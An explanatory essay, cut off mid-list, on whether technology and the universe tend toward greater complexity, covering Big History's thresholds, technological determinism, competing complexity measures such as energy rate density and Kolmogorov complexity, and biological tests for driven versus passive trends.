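# Does technology tend toward greater complexity, and can its course be steered?

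## What does it mean to say that technology has a direction?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* defines technology roughly as the things people make for practical ends, together with the knowledge of how to devise and make them. This includes a stone axe and the skill of chipping one, as well as a power grid and the engineering knowledge behind it. Later technologies tend to have more parts, use more energy and depend on more earlier inventions. Saying that technology has a direction means at least that this pattern is real. People who say it usually also mean that something drives the pattern, or that much the same machines would have appeared whoever had been in charge.

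Most of the arguments come from two bodies of writing. The first is Big History, which studies the past as one account from the Big Bang to the present. In most versions, human machinery is a late stage in a very long rise of complexity. The second is a debate among historians, philosophers and social scientists over technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society more than society shapes it. A reader could accept everything in Big History and still be undecided about technological determinism.

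### The eight thresholds

The historian David Christian began teaching Big History at Macquarie University in Sydney in 1989. A specialist in Russia, he had come to worry that national histories taught students to see humanity as a set of rival tribes. In *We Need A Modern Origin Story*, Christian (2015) writes that the early universe was very simple, with clouds of hydrogen and helium at almost the same density and temperature everywhere. More complex things appeared over the next 13.8 billion years, but only where conditions were just right ("Goldilocks conditions").

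Christian divides this story at eight thresholds. Bain, in *An Introduction to Big History*, a text for schools, defines a threshold as a moment when particular ingredients come together under Goldilocks conditions and form something new and more complex. "More complex" here means having more parts, in a new arrangement. This definition is loose, and scientists who try to measure complexity disagree about which measure to use.

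The Big Bang is the first threshold, since nothing else could happen without it. Stars are the second. Gravity squeezed clouds of hydrogen until they lit up, and energy then flowed from these hot, dense places into the cold, empty space around them. The third is the heavier elements, which formed in dying stars and made new materials possible. Planets are the fourth. The solar wind drove most of the hydrogen and helium out of the inner solar system, leaving the rocky planets there chemically rich.

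Life is the fifth threshold. Christian argues that a star makes its own environment, whereas a living thing has to survive in surroundings that keep changing. It therefore needs information about those changes and some way to respond to them. Our own species is the sixth threshold, because humans are capable of what Christian calls collective learning. Chimpanzee mothers can teach their young to fish for termites with a stick, but there is no sign that chimpanzee knowledge accumulates. Human language is efficient enough that people gain knowledge faster than they lose it from one generation to the next. The seventh threshold is agriculture, and the eighth is the modern world with its fossil fuels. Only the last three thresholds bear on the question of technology.

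Fred Spier, who taught Big History in Amsterdam and worked closely with Christian in the 1990s, wants the field to drop thresholds altogether. His main complaint, in Spier (2022), *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History*, is that nobody has stated what makes a change a threshold. Several changes that brought greater complexity are missing from the list, including life that captures sunlight, complex life, the move onto land, the control of fire and the rise of states. The list has also changed. The eighth threshold was the "Modern Revolution" in Christian's 2011 TED talk, but in his 2018 book it was the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity marks the whole planet.

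Spier also objects that the scheme's scope narrows. The first three thresholds concern the entire universe, the next one solar system, and the rest one planet and then one species on it. Human history, even if it is dated from seven million years ago, takes up about 0.05 percent of the time since the Big Bang. Spier counts four of the eight thresholds within it, though Christian's list has three there. The scheme also leaves out loss. Spier would add "collective forgetting" alongside collective learning, and he points out that humans have been simplifying the biosphere for some 12,000 years.

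Christian concedes a good part of this. He calls the division into eight "just a convenience", and in *The Ninth Threshold* he tells students that he could have picked many more, and that these are among the most interesting if you happen to be a human being on Earth. Solis and LePoire (2023), in *Review and Analysis of Big History Periodization Approaches*, defend dividing the past into periods. They say the narrowing to Earth is unavoidable for now because humans know far more about it than about any other planet. But they accept that the criteria need work, and their own survey lends Spier some support. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has seven ages, Robert Aunger has sixteen periods, and the biophysicist Harold Morowitz has twenty-eight steps. Each of Aunger's periods begins when a new kind of system taps a new source of energy and then persists.

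The most important objection here is that Christian's thresholds lack a criterion. Spier accepts that complexity has risen, and his own books trace transitions to greater complexity as well as declines. But Christian chose his eight thresholds because complexity rose at them. They are useful for teaching, but they are poor evidence that the rise is steady or accelerating, or that another threshold is due. Christian's candidate for a ninth is a "conscious planet", whose inhabitants manage it deliberately, while other writers nominate artificial intelligence, and the list of eight provides no way to choose between them.

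### Four claims about one lamp

Someone who says technology has a direction may mean that complexity has risen, that some process pushes it up, that particular technologies are bound to appear, or that deliberate effort cannot change technology's course. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Electric lighting can illustrate the differences between them.

Technology can become more complex without anything pushing it that way. Lighting, for example, went from candles, made of wax and a wick, to early electric lamps, which had a filament in an evacuated glass bulb and needed wiring, switches and a generating station. Suppose that inventors had tried changes at random, simplifying as often as they complicated. Lighting started with an open fire, which is close to the simplest light source possible, so it could become much more complex but hardly any simpler. The most complex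 lamps would then have grown more complex over the centuries even if nothing favoured complexity, and candles would still be on sale, as they are today.

Now suppose there was a push toward complexity. Perhaps towns with bright, centrally supplied light drew more trade, and other towns copied them. That would have favoured elaborate lighting, but not necessarily electric lighting. Gas companies already had works, mains and meters. In the 1880s Carl Auer von Welsbach invented the gas mantle, a mesh that glows white in a flame, and gaslight went on competing with electric lamps for years. Under the same push, gaslight could have developed further.

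The best reason to think that the electric lamp in particular was bound to come is what it depended on. A tech tree is a network that links each technology to the earlier ones it needed. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces the idea to a 1980 board game, Civilization, and its fame to Sid Meier's 1991 computer game. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer and programmer, has since built a tree for real history. Open Culture's *A Visualization of the History of Technology* (2025) follows one branch back from the smartphone, which needed strengthened glass, the multi-touch screen and the camera phone, through the mobile radio telephone of 1946 to glassmaking in about 1500 BC. *Historical Tech Tree*, by a blogger, Dan (2025), reproduces a part of the tree in which the discovery of electromagnetic induction in 1831 leads to the dynamo and to alternating current. Once inventors had dynamos and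 good vacuum pumps, several of them could develop a practical filament lamp, and by about 1880 both Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States had one.

Even if some such lamp was certain to appear by then, deliberate effort still shaped much of its course. Engineers and investors fought over whether to use direct or alternating current. Starting in 2009, the European Union phased out most filament bulbs, which moved households to other kinds of lamp sooner.

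Tech trees need some care as evidence. A dependency shows what could not have come earlier, but not what had to come next. People made glass for more than three thousand years without making a telephone. In games, the designer decides what comes next. Ghys compared the trees in four historical strategy games and found three forms of determinism: the trees force a set sequence, make technology drive social change, and use technology to define whole eras and civilisations. The designers also differed widely over which technologies to include and what effects to give them. A tree of real history has another weakness, because it mostly includes technologies that succeeded. LePoire, Grinin and Korotayev, in *Introduction. Complexity as a Pivotal Process of Big History and Evolution*, make the same criticism of their own field, which they say usually leaves out options that were open but came to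 nothing.

Even if a technology was not bound to appear, it may be that no one could have steered it. An outcome is contingent if it depends on events that could easily have gone otherwise, and many such events are nobody's decision. Bain takes an example from the geologist Walter Alvarez, who organises Big History without thresholds and gives rare accidents a large part in it. About 66 million years ago, a comet or asteroid struck what is now Mexico and wiped out the dinosaurs, and mammals spread into the space they left. In Alvarez's view, humans exist only because of that impact, a contingent event that no one controlled.

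### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Christian describes a universe with no creator or purpose, in which complex things arise blindly. Yet he also says that if a species on another planet accumulates information as humans do, you can "guarantee" something like an Anthropocene after a few hundred thousand years.

This is inevitability in a weak sense, meaning that something is certain to happen eventually. The time window is enormous, and almost any planet-wide industry would fit the description. In the strong sense, a technology is certain to arrive soon and in a particular form. For example, it would have been certain that Edison's company would be selling direct current for filament lamps in Manhattan in 1882. Evidence for weak inevitability gives very little support to the strong kind. Several inventors closing in on the same lamp is decent evidence that someone would have made one within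 a few decades, but almost no evidence that the type of current, the price, the owner of the wires or the year was inevitable.

Even a prediction that a technology will arrive "eventually" holds only if a society able to build it survives and continues to want it, a condition people seldom state. And an outcome that is certain in the long run can still come thirty years earlier or later, which is negligible on the scale of cosmic history but is most of a person's working life.

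### Technological determinism and the other kind

Technological determinism combines two independent claims. The first is that each invention prepares the way for the next, with little influence from human wishes. The second is that technology shapes society. The stock illustration of the second is Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist, although scholars dispute whether he thought that technology alone fixes the social order. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first, believing that inventors could have taken many paths but that whatever they built would have remade society.

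Philosophers use the word "determinism" on its own for a different thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, it holds that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. This applies to every event, including the weather and a legislator's vote, so it implies nothing about technology in particular. If it is true, a ban on filament bulbs has prior causes, but the ban still removes the bulbs from shops. Technological determinism also doesn't require every event to have a sufficient cause. If five people are working toward the same lamp, a chance accident to one of them may change who gets the patent but little else.

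The encyclopedia also distinguishes determinism from fatalism, the view that some events will happen no matter what we do. Under determinism, events happen because of their causes, which can include human decisions. The claim that deliberate effort cannot change the course of technology is much closer to fatalism, so it needs a separate argument for why such efforts would fail, for instance that a rival always builds whatever one country refuses to build. Predictability is also separate from determinism. A world with fixed laws may be too complicated for anyone inside it to forecast, and parts of a world that involves chance can be easy to forecast. An accurate prediction of a new technology therefore doesn't prove that it had to arrive.

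### What there is to steer

Steering a technology means deliberately changing its development, and people can try to change at least five things. The first and most drastic is whether the technology appears at all. No one seriously tried to prevent electric light, and proving that such an attempt would have failed wouldn't show that the other four are beyond control. The second is timing, which a government can delay by refusing licences or bring forward by paying for research. The third is the order in which inventions are adopted. The same inventions do quite different amounts of harm depending on whether fuses and reliable insulation come before companies wire ordinary houses or after the first fires. The fourth is form, which was at stake in the contest between alternating and direct current, and again when regulators restricted filament bulbs. The fifth is use, which governments changed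 without altering the lamps when they blacked out whole cities at night during the Second World War.

Anyone who argues that technology cannot be steered therefore has to say which part of it they mean. How easily people can steer a technology also depends on when they try. In 1980 the social scientist David Collingridge described a dilemma, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know them, the technology is part of daily life, and investors and developers have a stake in keeping it as it is. A town council choosing its first generator could easily have picked either alternating or direct current, but it had little idea of what would later depend on the choice. Collingridge did not conclude that control was impossible. He wanted developers and policy makers to be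 accountable for their choices, and he wanted innovation to stay easy to correct and reverse, so that people could still act on what they learned late.

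## Can complexity be measured well enough to say that it rises?

Showing that complexity has risen, rather than assuming it as Christian's thresholds do, requires a measure that can be calculated for a star, a beetle and a steam engine without deciding beforehand which should rank highest. The physicist Seth Lloyd has listed more than forty candidates, as Solis (2023) notes in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, and historians have further scales for whole societies. These measures disagree, sometimes even about whether complexity is rising or falling.

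### Why information alone will not do

One way to measure a thing's complexity is by how much information it takes to describe it. Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, makes this exact. If the description is written as a string of digits, its complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string. A string of a billion zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The choice of programming language hardly matters, since a program in one language can include a translator for another, which adds only a fixed length.

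A billion digits from rolls of a ten-sided die follow no pattern, so the shortest program that prints them has to contain them all. Random noise therefore gets the highest score. If you ground a clock to dust and recorded the position of every grain, the dust would score higher than the clock. Patternless strings are typical because short programs are scarce. A simple count shows that fewer than one string of bits in a thousand can be produced by a program at least eleven bits shorter than the string.

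Algorithmic complexity is also hard to use in practice, because no general procedure can calculate it. Trying every program in order of length fails because some programs never stop, and no method can always distinguish these from slow ones. Researchers instead estimate the complexity of a string by compressing it with ordinary software such as gzip, but the size of the compressed file is only an upper limit on the true figure.

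Genome length is a poor measure of an organism's complexity, even though a genome is already a string. Chaisson (2014) reports in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* that the human genome has 3.2 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. That is about nine times as many as a pufferfish has, but wheat has 17 billion and a lungfish about 133 billion. Counting genes doesn't help, since humans (22,300) have fewer than scorpions (33,000), bananas (37,000) and apples (57,000). Genome length fails for almost the opposite reason to the die rolls. Large genomes are full of repeated sequences, and bread wheat carries three similar sets of chromosomes.

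A better measure would give low scores to a billion zeros and to the die rolls, and a high score to a working clock. Murray Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed such a measure in 1996, called effective complexity. They defined it as "the length of a concise description of the system's perceived regularities" (quoted in Ruijgrok, 2026, *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*). You separate what is regular in a thing from what is random, and measure only the description of the regular part. For the die rolls, that description is "a billion independent digits, all equally likely", which is short. For the clock, it includes the wheels, their teeth and the way they mesh. For the dust, it is little more than the size of the grains and how they are spread.

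The weak point is the word "perceived". Somebody has to decide which details are regularities and which are noise, and a different decision gives a different score. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, discuss a stricter relative called sophistication, which removes that decision. Call the string x, and look for a set S of strings that contains it. You can then describe x in two steps: a program that lists S, and the position of x in the list. The second step takes about log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. Now consider only the sets for which the two steps together are nearly as short as the best possible description:

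K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

Here K is algorithmic complexity and c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among these sets. It is the size of the pattern alone, since all the noise is described in the second step.

If a short program that includes some randomness produces x, then "the typical outputs of this program" is a short description of a suitable S, so x almost certainly has low sophistication, however intricate it looks. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that sophistication never grows large in the physical systems that interest them, which start simply and follow simple rules. If the universe is like that, its sophistication has barely risen since the Big Bang. I doubt anyone would infer that little has happened since then, so sophistication isn't what people mean by rising complexity.

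Logical depth, proposed by Charles Bennett, is the time that the shortest program for producing an object takes to run. A very intricate picture can have low logical depth if that program runs quickly, and nobody has a good way to estimate logical depth. Functional information instead measures how rare the arrangements are that perform a specified task.

### Energy per gram

Chaisson gave up on information altogether. He finds both information and entropy too abstract, hard to define to everyone's satisfaction and harder still to measure. Energy has an agreed definition and agreed units, and scientists have already measured it for stars, forests and power grids. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, therefore proposes this measure:

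energy rate density = energy passing through the system per second ÷ mass of the system

His unit is the erg per second per gram, and ten million ergs make one joule. His table, first published online in 2010, gives typical values:

| System | Age (billions of years) | Energy rate density (erg per second per gram) |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 |
| Earth's geosphere | 4 | 75 |
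| Plants | 3 | 900 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 |

The Sun's value is its luminosity divided by its mass. It gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its value is about 2 ergs per second per gram. A 70-kilogram person going about an ordinary day uses 130 watts, or 1.3 billion ergs per second. Dividing by 70,000 grams gives about 18,600, so per gram a person uses energy about nine thousand times as fast as the Sun releases it. For society, Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, starts with 7.3 billion people using 19 trillion watts and gets 50 joules per second per kilogram, which equals the 500,000 ergs per second per gram in the table.

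Chaisson's measure often gives sensible results for things of the same kind. The newborn Sun scored about 1. It will reach 120 as a red giant, with a core of one composition inside shells of another, then fall to about 0.002 as a white dwarf, a cooling ball of mostly carbon. Chaisson also finds higher values in later land plants than in earlier ones, and in mammals than in reptiles.

Chaisson explains that he divides energy use by mass because stars and galaxies use vastly more total energy than anything alive, yet life is probably more complex. So he ranked life above stars before he had a measure, and chose one that preserved that ranking. His table therefore isn't independent evidence that life is more complex than stars. The ranking also doesn't always hold. By Chaisson's own figures, a star ten times as massive as the Sun reaches 4,000 while it fuses oxygen, more than four times the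 value for plants.

### Bacteria, candles and computer chips

Ken Solis, a physician, compares energy rate density to a new test for heart attacks. Doctors would check such a test against electrocardiograms and the blood tests they already trust. If the new test were the only evidence of a heart attack, it would appear to be right every time. Chaisson doesn't check energy rate density against any other measure of complexity, so he has little reason to reject a strange result. In his 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*, he wrote that a Pentium II computer chip was more complex than a human brain. The chip scored about 100 billion and the brain 150,000. Solis points out that the brain has at least 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them.

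The measure works less well for living things. A common soil bacterium can score 10 million and *E. coli* 1 million, while the average plant scores 900 and a person riding a bicycle about 100,000. Bacteria that live where food is scarce may score only about 1, so bacteria alone cover a wider range than Chaisson's entire table. Chaisson expects exceptions to any pattern this broad. He also suggests that the soil bacterium's burst of activity makes up for long periods as a dormant spore, and that small cells have a lot of surface for their volume. Solis answers that *E. coli* forms no spores, and that plants lie dormant too. An average trend might still exist, but with scores like these the measure can't be used to rank one organism against another.

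Solis also objects that the proposal is about free energy, the part that can do useful work, while most of the published figures are for total energy, including waste heat. Chaisson acknowledges this discrepancy. It means that if two machines do the same job, the more wasteful one gets the higher score.

Lighting shows how badly this measure can go wrong. A 50-gram candle gives off roughly 75 watts, nearly all of it as heat, and so scores about 15 million. An LED lamp might weigh 60 grams, draw 9 watts and score 1.5 million. The lamp scores a tenth as much as the candle, even though it contains a semiconductor and a circuit to power it and gives far more light.

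A processor module for a data centre might weigh 1.5 kilograms and draw 700 watts. Its score would be 7 billion ergs per second divided by 1,500 grams, or about 4.7 million ergs per second per gram. That is nine times the score of human society as a whole, which includes the module's designers and the power stations that supply it. If engineers did the same calculations with 350 watts, the score would halve.

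Society's score depends heavily on what is counted as part of it. Chaisson's figures imply a mass of about 52 kilograms per person, which covers only people's bodies. Solis notes that Chaisson leaves out buildings and roads. Yet much of the 19 trillion watts goes into heating buildings and running vehicles and factories. Adding just one tonne of these things per person lowers society's score to about 25,000, not far above one person's and below the table's figure for animals.

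Solis doubts that machines belong in the comparison at all. Complexity researchers commonly look for several features in a complex system, including self-organisation, adaptation and behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts. Cars and aircraft have many interacting parts but lack nearly all the other features. So someone who calls a jet engine more complex than a waterwheel is talking about the number and arrangement of its parts, while an ecologist who calls a forest complex usually means more than that.

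Chaisson is right that energy can be measured where information often can't, and his figures show that living bodies and industrial societies pass a great deal of energy through very little matter. How much this tells us about complexity depends on how closely energy flow and complexity are correlated, which precise units can't establish. Solis suspects that the two roughly match across the major steps from stars to cells to animals, but thinks researchers would need many more examples at each level to know.

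### Cream in coffee

Entropy does reliably tend to rise in a closed system. Physicists here define it as the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same at large scale. When cream sits in a layer on top of coffee, entropy is low because swapping any of the cream with coffee would be visible. Once the two have mixed, entropy is high because countless swaps make no visible difference.

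Complexity seems to behave differently from entropy. A cup of coffee with cream is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits on top, and at the end, when the two are evenly mixed. In between, there may be swirls and tendrils that would take pages to describe. Gell-Mann's 1994 book *The Quark and the Jaguar* contains an early version of the idea. According to *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which infers complexity from the pace of change, Gell-Mann argued that complexity can grow along with entropy only up to a point.

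Aaronson and colleagues tried to measure this in a simulated cup of coffee. They filled the top half of a square grid with cream particles and the bottom half with coffee particles. At each step, their program swapped a neighbouring pair of coffee and cream particles. To estimate entropy, they compressed the whole picture with gzip and used the file size. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the picture by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it. They then sorted the averages into three shades, compressed the result, and called its file size the apparent complexity. Blurring removes the random speckle, so only the larger shapes take up space in the file. In the published results, entropy kept rising, while apparent complexity rose to a peak and then fell.

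Brent Werness, a probability theorist, found a serious error in the experiment within days, as Aaronson reported in a June 2014 blog post also called *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*. At the boundaries between shades in the blurred picture, tiny fluctuations push cells into one shade or the other, and this had probably created the peak. An earlier mathematical result implies that the simulated cup never becomes complex. Swapping neighbours at random produces a smooth gradient, and the average shade of every row can be calculated from the size of the grid and the time elapsed. For a simpler version, in which the particles do not interact, the team had already proved that the blurred picture takes only about log₂ n + log₂ t bits to describe, plus a constant, where n is the width of the grid and t the number of steps.

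Aaronson maintained that the general idea and the measure were sound, and that the team had chosen a bad example. On his podcast *Mindscape* in June 2025, the physicist Sean Carroll described a better one, a "tectonic" model in which the program shifts whole blocks of random size sideways or up and down. Apparent complexity rises and falls in this model. The team had still not published the revised paper. Carroll calls the pattern "quasi-robust", meaning that it happens naturally but doesn't have to. His results suggest that, for apparent complexity to rise, something must move large amounts of material together, as a spoon does in a cup and gravity does in the universe.

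Ruijgrok nevertheless finds that complexity rises and falls in plain diffusion, without stirring. The model is a line of 800 segments, averaged in groups of 40 and sorted into 12 shades. Complexity is the number of runs of the same shade. It starts at 2 (a white half and a black half), climbs to 12 as a gradient forms, and ends at 1. Ruijgrok's result differs from that of Aaronson's team largely because they measure complexity differently. A list of runs has to include every step in the gradient, whereas the shortest program can calculate all the steps from one formula.

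Ruijgrok built descriptions from flat steps because human eyes are good at picking out edges. The ear breaks sound into waves, and a sharp edge is highly complex when described with waves. Described this way, the cup would be most complex at the start, when the edge between cream and coffee is sharp, and would get steadily simpler because diffusion smooths away the finest waves first. So the complexity of the same diffusing cream can rise and fall, stay low throughout, or only fall, depending on how one measures it.

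Carroll expects the complexity of the universe to rise and then fall. Soon after the Big Bang, the universe was hot, dense and smooth, and a few numbers would have been enough to describe it. In about 10¹⁰⁰ years, once the last large black holes have evaporated, it will be almost empty and just as easy to describe. He estimates that the entropy of the part we can see has risen from about 10⁸⁸ in the early universe to 10¹⁰³ today, and will eventually reach about 10¹²². He can't give a comparable figure for complexity, so he can't say how near the peak is. Star formation peaked about four billion years after the Big Bang, and most of the stars that will ever exist have already formed. Life and technology might still add a great deal of complexity, but nobody knows how to compare it with the complexity of stars.

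### Which claims survive a change of measure

The claim that the universe has more structure now than soon after the Big Bang holds up well. No short description would give the positions of today's galaxies, let alone the layout of a city. Apparent complexity, effective complexity and energy rate density all support the claim. Sophistication is the main exception, but it also would not distinguish a cloud of hydrogen from a rainforest if both came from simple laws and chance.

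We can also say fairly safely that the most complex things on Earth have become more complex. Three billion years ago they were single cells or colonies of them. An animal has many kinds of cell that interact in many ways, so any measure based on parts and their interactions will rank it above those early forms. Such a measure will also rank a power grid above its generators. Energy rate density is a poor guide for comparing a whole with its parts, since it ranks the Sun above its galaxy and brains above the bodies that contain them.

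Neither claim requires a steady rise. *On the Arrow of Time and Organized Complexity in the Universe* (2023) proposes a "law of increasing complexity" that explicitly allows for setbacks. Mass extinctions, for example, reduced the complexity of life on Earth, but it later rose above all earlier levels. Nor do the claims imply that everything has become more complex. Bacteria still exist, and most of the universe's hydrogen has not fused into heavier elements.

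Exact rankings and growth rates depend on how complexity is measured. Chaisson's curve of energy per gram rises roughly exponentially, but there is no reason to expect the same shape from a count of parts or the size of a compressed file. A claim that human society is a million times as complex as the Milky Way is meaningful only under the measure that produced it. The same caution applies to machines, since energy per gram has risen in engines but fell in lighting when LED lamps replaced candles.

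## Does anything push complexity upward?

In his 1996 book *Full House*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the most complex living things could have become more complex over billions of years without anything favouring complexity. Life began close to the simplest form that can survive, so its descendants had plenty of room to become more complex and almost none to become simpler. Even if they lost parts as often as they gained them, a few would become much more complex. Bacteria have remained simple and are still everywhere.

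Biologists call a rise of this kind a passive trend. In a driven trend, something favours increases over decreases, so lineages tend to become more complex even when they are already far from the minimum. Both kinds of trend can raise average complexity, but the most complex lineages will probably keep becoming more complex if the trend is driven, while they are equally likely to become simpler if it is passive.

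### A random walk beside a wall

Gould used the example of a drunk who leaves a bar and staggers along the pavement between the wall of the bar and the gutter. The drunk always ends up in the gutter, although he never aims for it.

To put numbers on this, remove the gutter and let a walker start at the wall. A coin toss decides whether each step goes toward the wall or away from it, except that a walker touching the wall can only step away. After one step the distance is 1. After two it is either 0 or 2, so the average is still 1, and after three the average is 1.5. For longer walks there is a shortcut. The distance from this wall behaves exactly like the distance from the starting point in a walk with no wall, where the walker can go either way. After n steps, the end points of such walks form a bell curve with a standard deviation of √n. The average distance from the centre of a bell curve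 is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so

average distance ≈ √(2n/π)

This comes to about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000.

All of that average comes from the wall. During 10,000 steps, the walker is at the wall about 80 times, and each time it has to step outward. A fair coin toss decides each of the other 9,920 or so steps, so they add nothing to the average.

If a thousand walkers set out, the most crowded stretch after 10,000 steps is still the one beside the wall, but about one walker in twenty is more than 200 steps away, and the leader is typically about 340 steps out. With a million walkers the leader would be about 500 steps out, so the maximum rises with the number of walkers as well as with time. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes a second kind of passive trend, which Gould emphasised and which needs no wall. Lineages spread equally in both directions,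 and people notice a rise because they watch only the leading edge.

In this simple walk, the average distance grows more and more slowly, increasing only tenfold when the number of steps grows a hundredfold. A passive process could produce an accelerating rise only if the steps got bigger or more frequent.

### McShea's tests

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea worked out how to look for a push toward complexity in real data. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996) defines an animal's complexity as the number of different kinds of parts it has, or of different interactions between them, regardless of what they do. By this definition, a demolished car is as complex as a working one, which many people will find perverse. But the definition lets biologists measure complexity before deciding what each part is for, and it leaves open whether humans are especially complex.

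One way to test whether a trend toward complexity is driven is to track the simplest members of a group. If even they become more complex while the group is diversifying, the trend is probably driven. If they don't, the trend could be either passive or driven, because a weak push can leave a few simple members behind. A second test compares ancestors with their descendants. Far from the lower limit on complexity, a passive trend should produce about as many decreases as increases, while a driven trend should produce more increases. A third test examines a subgroup far from that limit. If its distribution also has a tail toward high complexity, as the whole group's does, a push is probably acting there too, since the limit is too distant to explain the pattern.

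McShea reviewed the fossil evidence and found mixed results. In arthropods that swam or crawled freely in water, the number of different kinds of leg rose over roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. For a time the minimum rose as well, which suggests a driven trend. Backbones gave the opposite result. Mammals have much more varied vertebrae than fish do, but the minimum stayed at the level of fish, and variety was no more likely to increase from ancestor to descendant than to decrease. Counts of cell types across all animals were inconclusive because their minimum never moved. Some trends went down. McShea treats living in colonies as a sign of greater complexity, but the share of corals that do so fell over the same period.

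McShea concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism". Researchers had tended to study groups in which they could already see complexity rising, and they had assumed that the complexity of a leg or a backbone represented that of the whole animal.

Later studies have reached different conclusions. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* applied these tests to the genomes of photosynthetic bacteria and reported a driven trend. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* examined the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives and rejected both a random walk and a steady long-term push. A model in which complexity moved in steps between favoured levels fitted better. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* used ancestor-descendant and subgroup tests and found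 that changes in complexity were directional and sustained. Even for arthropods, *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* accepts that body segments became more specialised but finds the origin and pace of the change unclear.

Gould was therefore right that a rising maximum is poor evidence of a push toward complexity, but he was probably wrong if he meant that no group has ever been pushed that way. The pushes found so far are limited to particular groups, body parts and periods, and none acts on all life.

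A passive trend can still involve natural selection, since the wall may exist because any cell that loses one more essential part dies. A driven trend can occur without selection.

### Parts that drift apart

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed such a trend in their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*. Under their "zero-force evolutionary law", diversity and complexity tend to increase when selection and other forces are absent. Their example is a new picket fence. At first all the pickets are the same, but over the years one fades, another splits and a third grows moss. The pickets become more varied, though nobody intended this and it doesn't improve the fence.

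When parts start out identical, random changes can only make them less alike. Suppose that each picket in a fence of identical pickets gets one unit darker or lighter every year, at random. The standard deviation of their shades starts at 0 and will be about 1 after one year and about 10 after a hundred. The differences keep growing on average even when they are already large, and unlike the drift of Gould's drunk, this growth doesn't depend on a wall.

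Something similar happens in genomes. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, each copy can lose a different part of the original gene's function, and the organism then needs both. The geneticist Michael Lynch argues that this happens in small populations because chance outweighs selection there, so the slightly harmful complications that mutation keeps adding survive. Lynch differs from McShea and Brandon in the details, but in both accounts complexity can build up without being useful.

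The zero-force law is hard to test in nature because McShea and Brandon allow selection to oppose the tendency toward complexity, for example by keeping all of a millipede's legs alike. Any failed prediction, such as the lack of bias toward increase in fossil backbones, can therefore be attributed to selection. A better test would use cases in which biologists know independently that selection is weak. The law also depends on McShea's definition of complexity, by which a fence becomes more complex as it rots because it has more kinds of picket. Few people would consider that an example of the complexity Big History describes.

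### When separate units become one

In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry instead listed the major changes in how life was organised. Replicating molecules came to live inside compartments, and separate genes joined into chromosomes. DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had served as both gene and enzyme. Simple cells merged into complex ones, clones gave way to sexual populations, and single cells formed animals, plants and fungi. Solitary animals formed colonies with castes that do not breed, and primate societies became human ones with language.

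In many of these transitions, units that had reproduced alone could afterwards reproduce only as part of something larger. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from free-living bacteria. They have since lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. Changes like this are hard to undo, so a rare event can raise complexity permanently. Each transition also changed how organisms store or pass on information. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry explain the transitions one by one and do not claim that evolution has a general tendency to produce them.

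McShea doubts that the list measures complexity. Some of the transitions put smaller units inside larger ones, but the move from RNA to DNA does not, and no single feature is common to all eight. McShea thinks the standard that best fits the list is closeness to humans.

*Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* looked for a bias by counting gains and losses of this kind of organisation on evolutionary trees. In most groups, increases were no more common than decreases, and in several, decreases were more common. Baker's yeast, for example, is a single-celled fungus with many-celled ancestors, and some bees have returned from colonies to solitary life. These tests are less informative about the rarest transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, which seems to have happened only once, so there is almost nothing to count.

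### The law of increasing functional information

A more ambitious proposal covers stars and minerals as well as life. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, argue that physics is missing a law. Their group includes the mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong, both of the Carnegie Institution in Washington. The law concerns functional information, a measure that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003 for molecules such as RNA. It records how rare the arrangements are that do a job at least as well as some standard:

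I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here x is the function, Eₓ is the standard of performance, and F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that meet it.

RNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strands ten letters long. If 1,024 of them stick to a certain target molecule with at least a given strength, that is 1 strand in 1,024, or 1 in 2¹⁰, so the functional information is 10 bits. If the required strength rises until only one strand meets it, the functional information is 20 bits, the most possible at this length. If every strand meets it, the functional information is 0.

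According to the proposed law, the functional information of a system will increase if it meets three conditions:

- It has many interacting components, which can combine in an enormous number of ways.
- Some process keeps producing different combinations.
- Combinations that perform some function are more likely to last.

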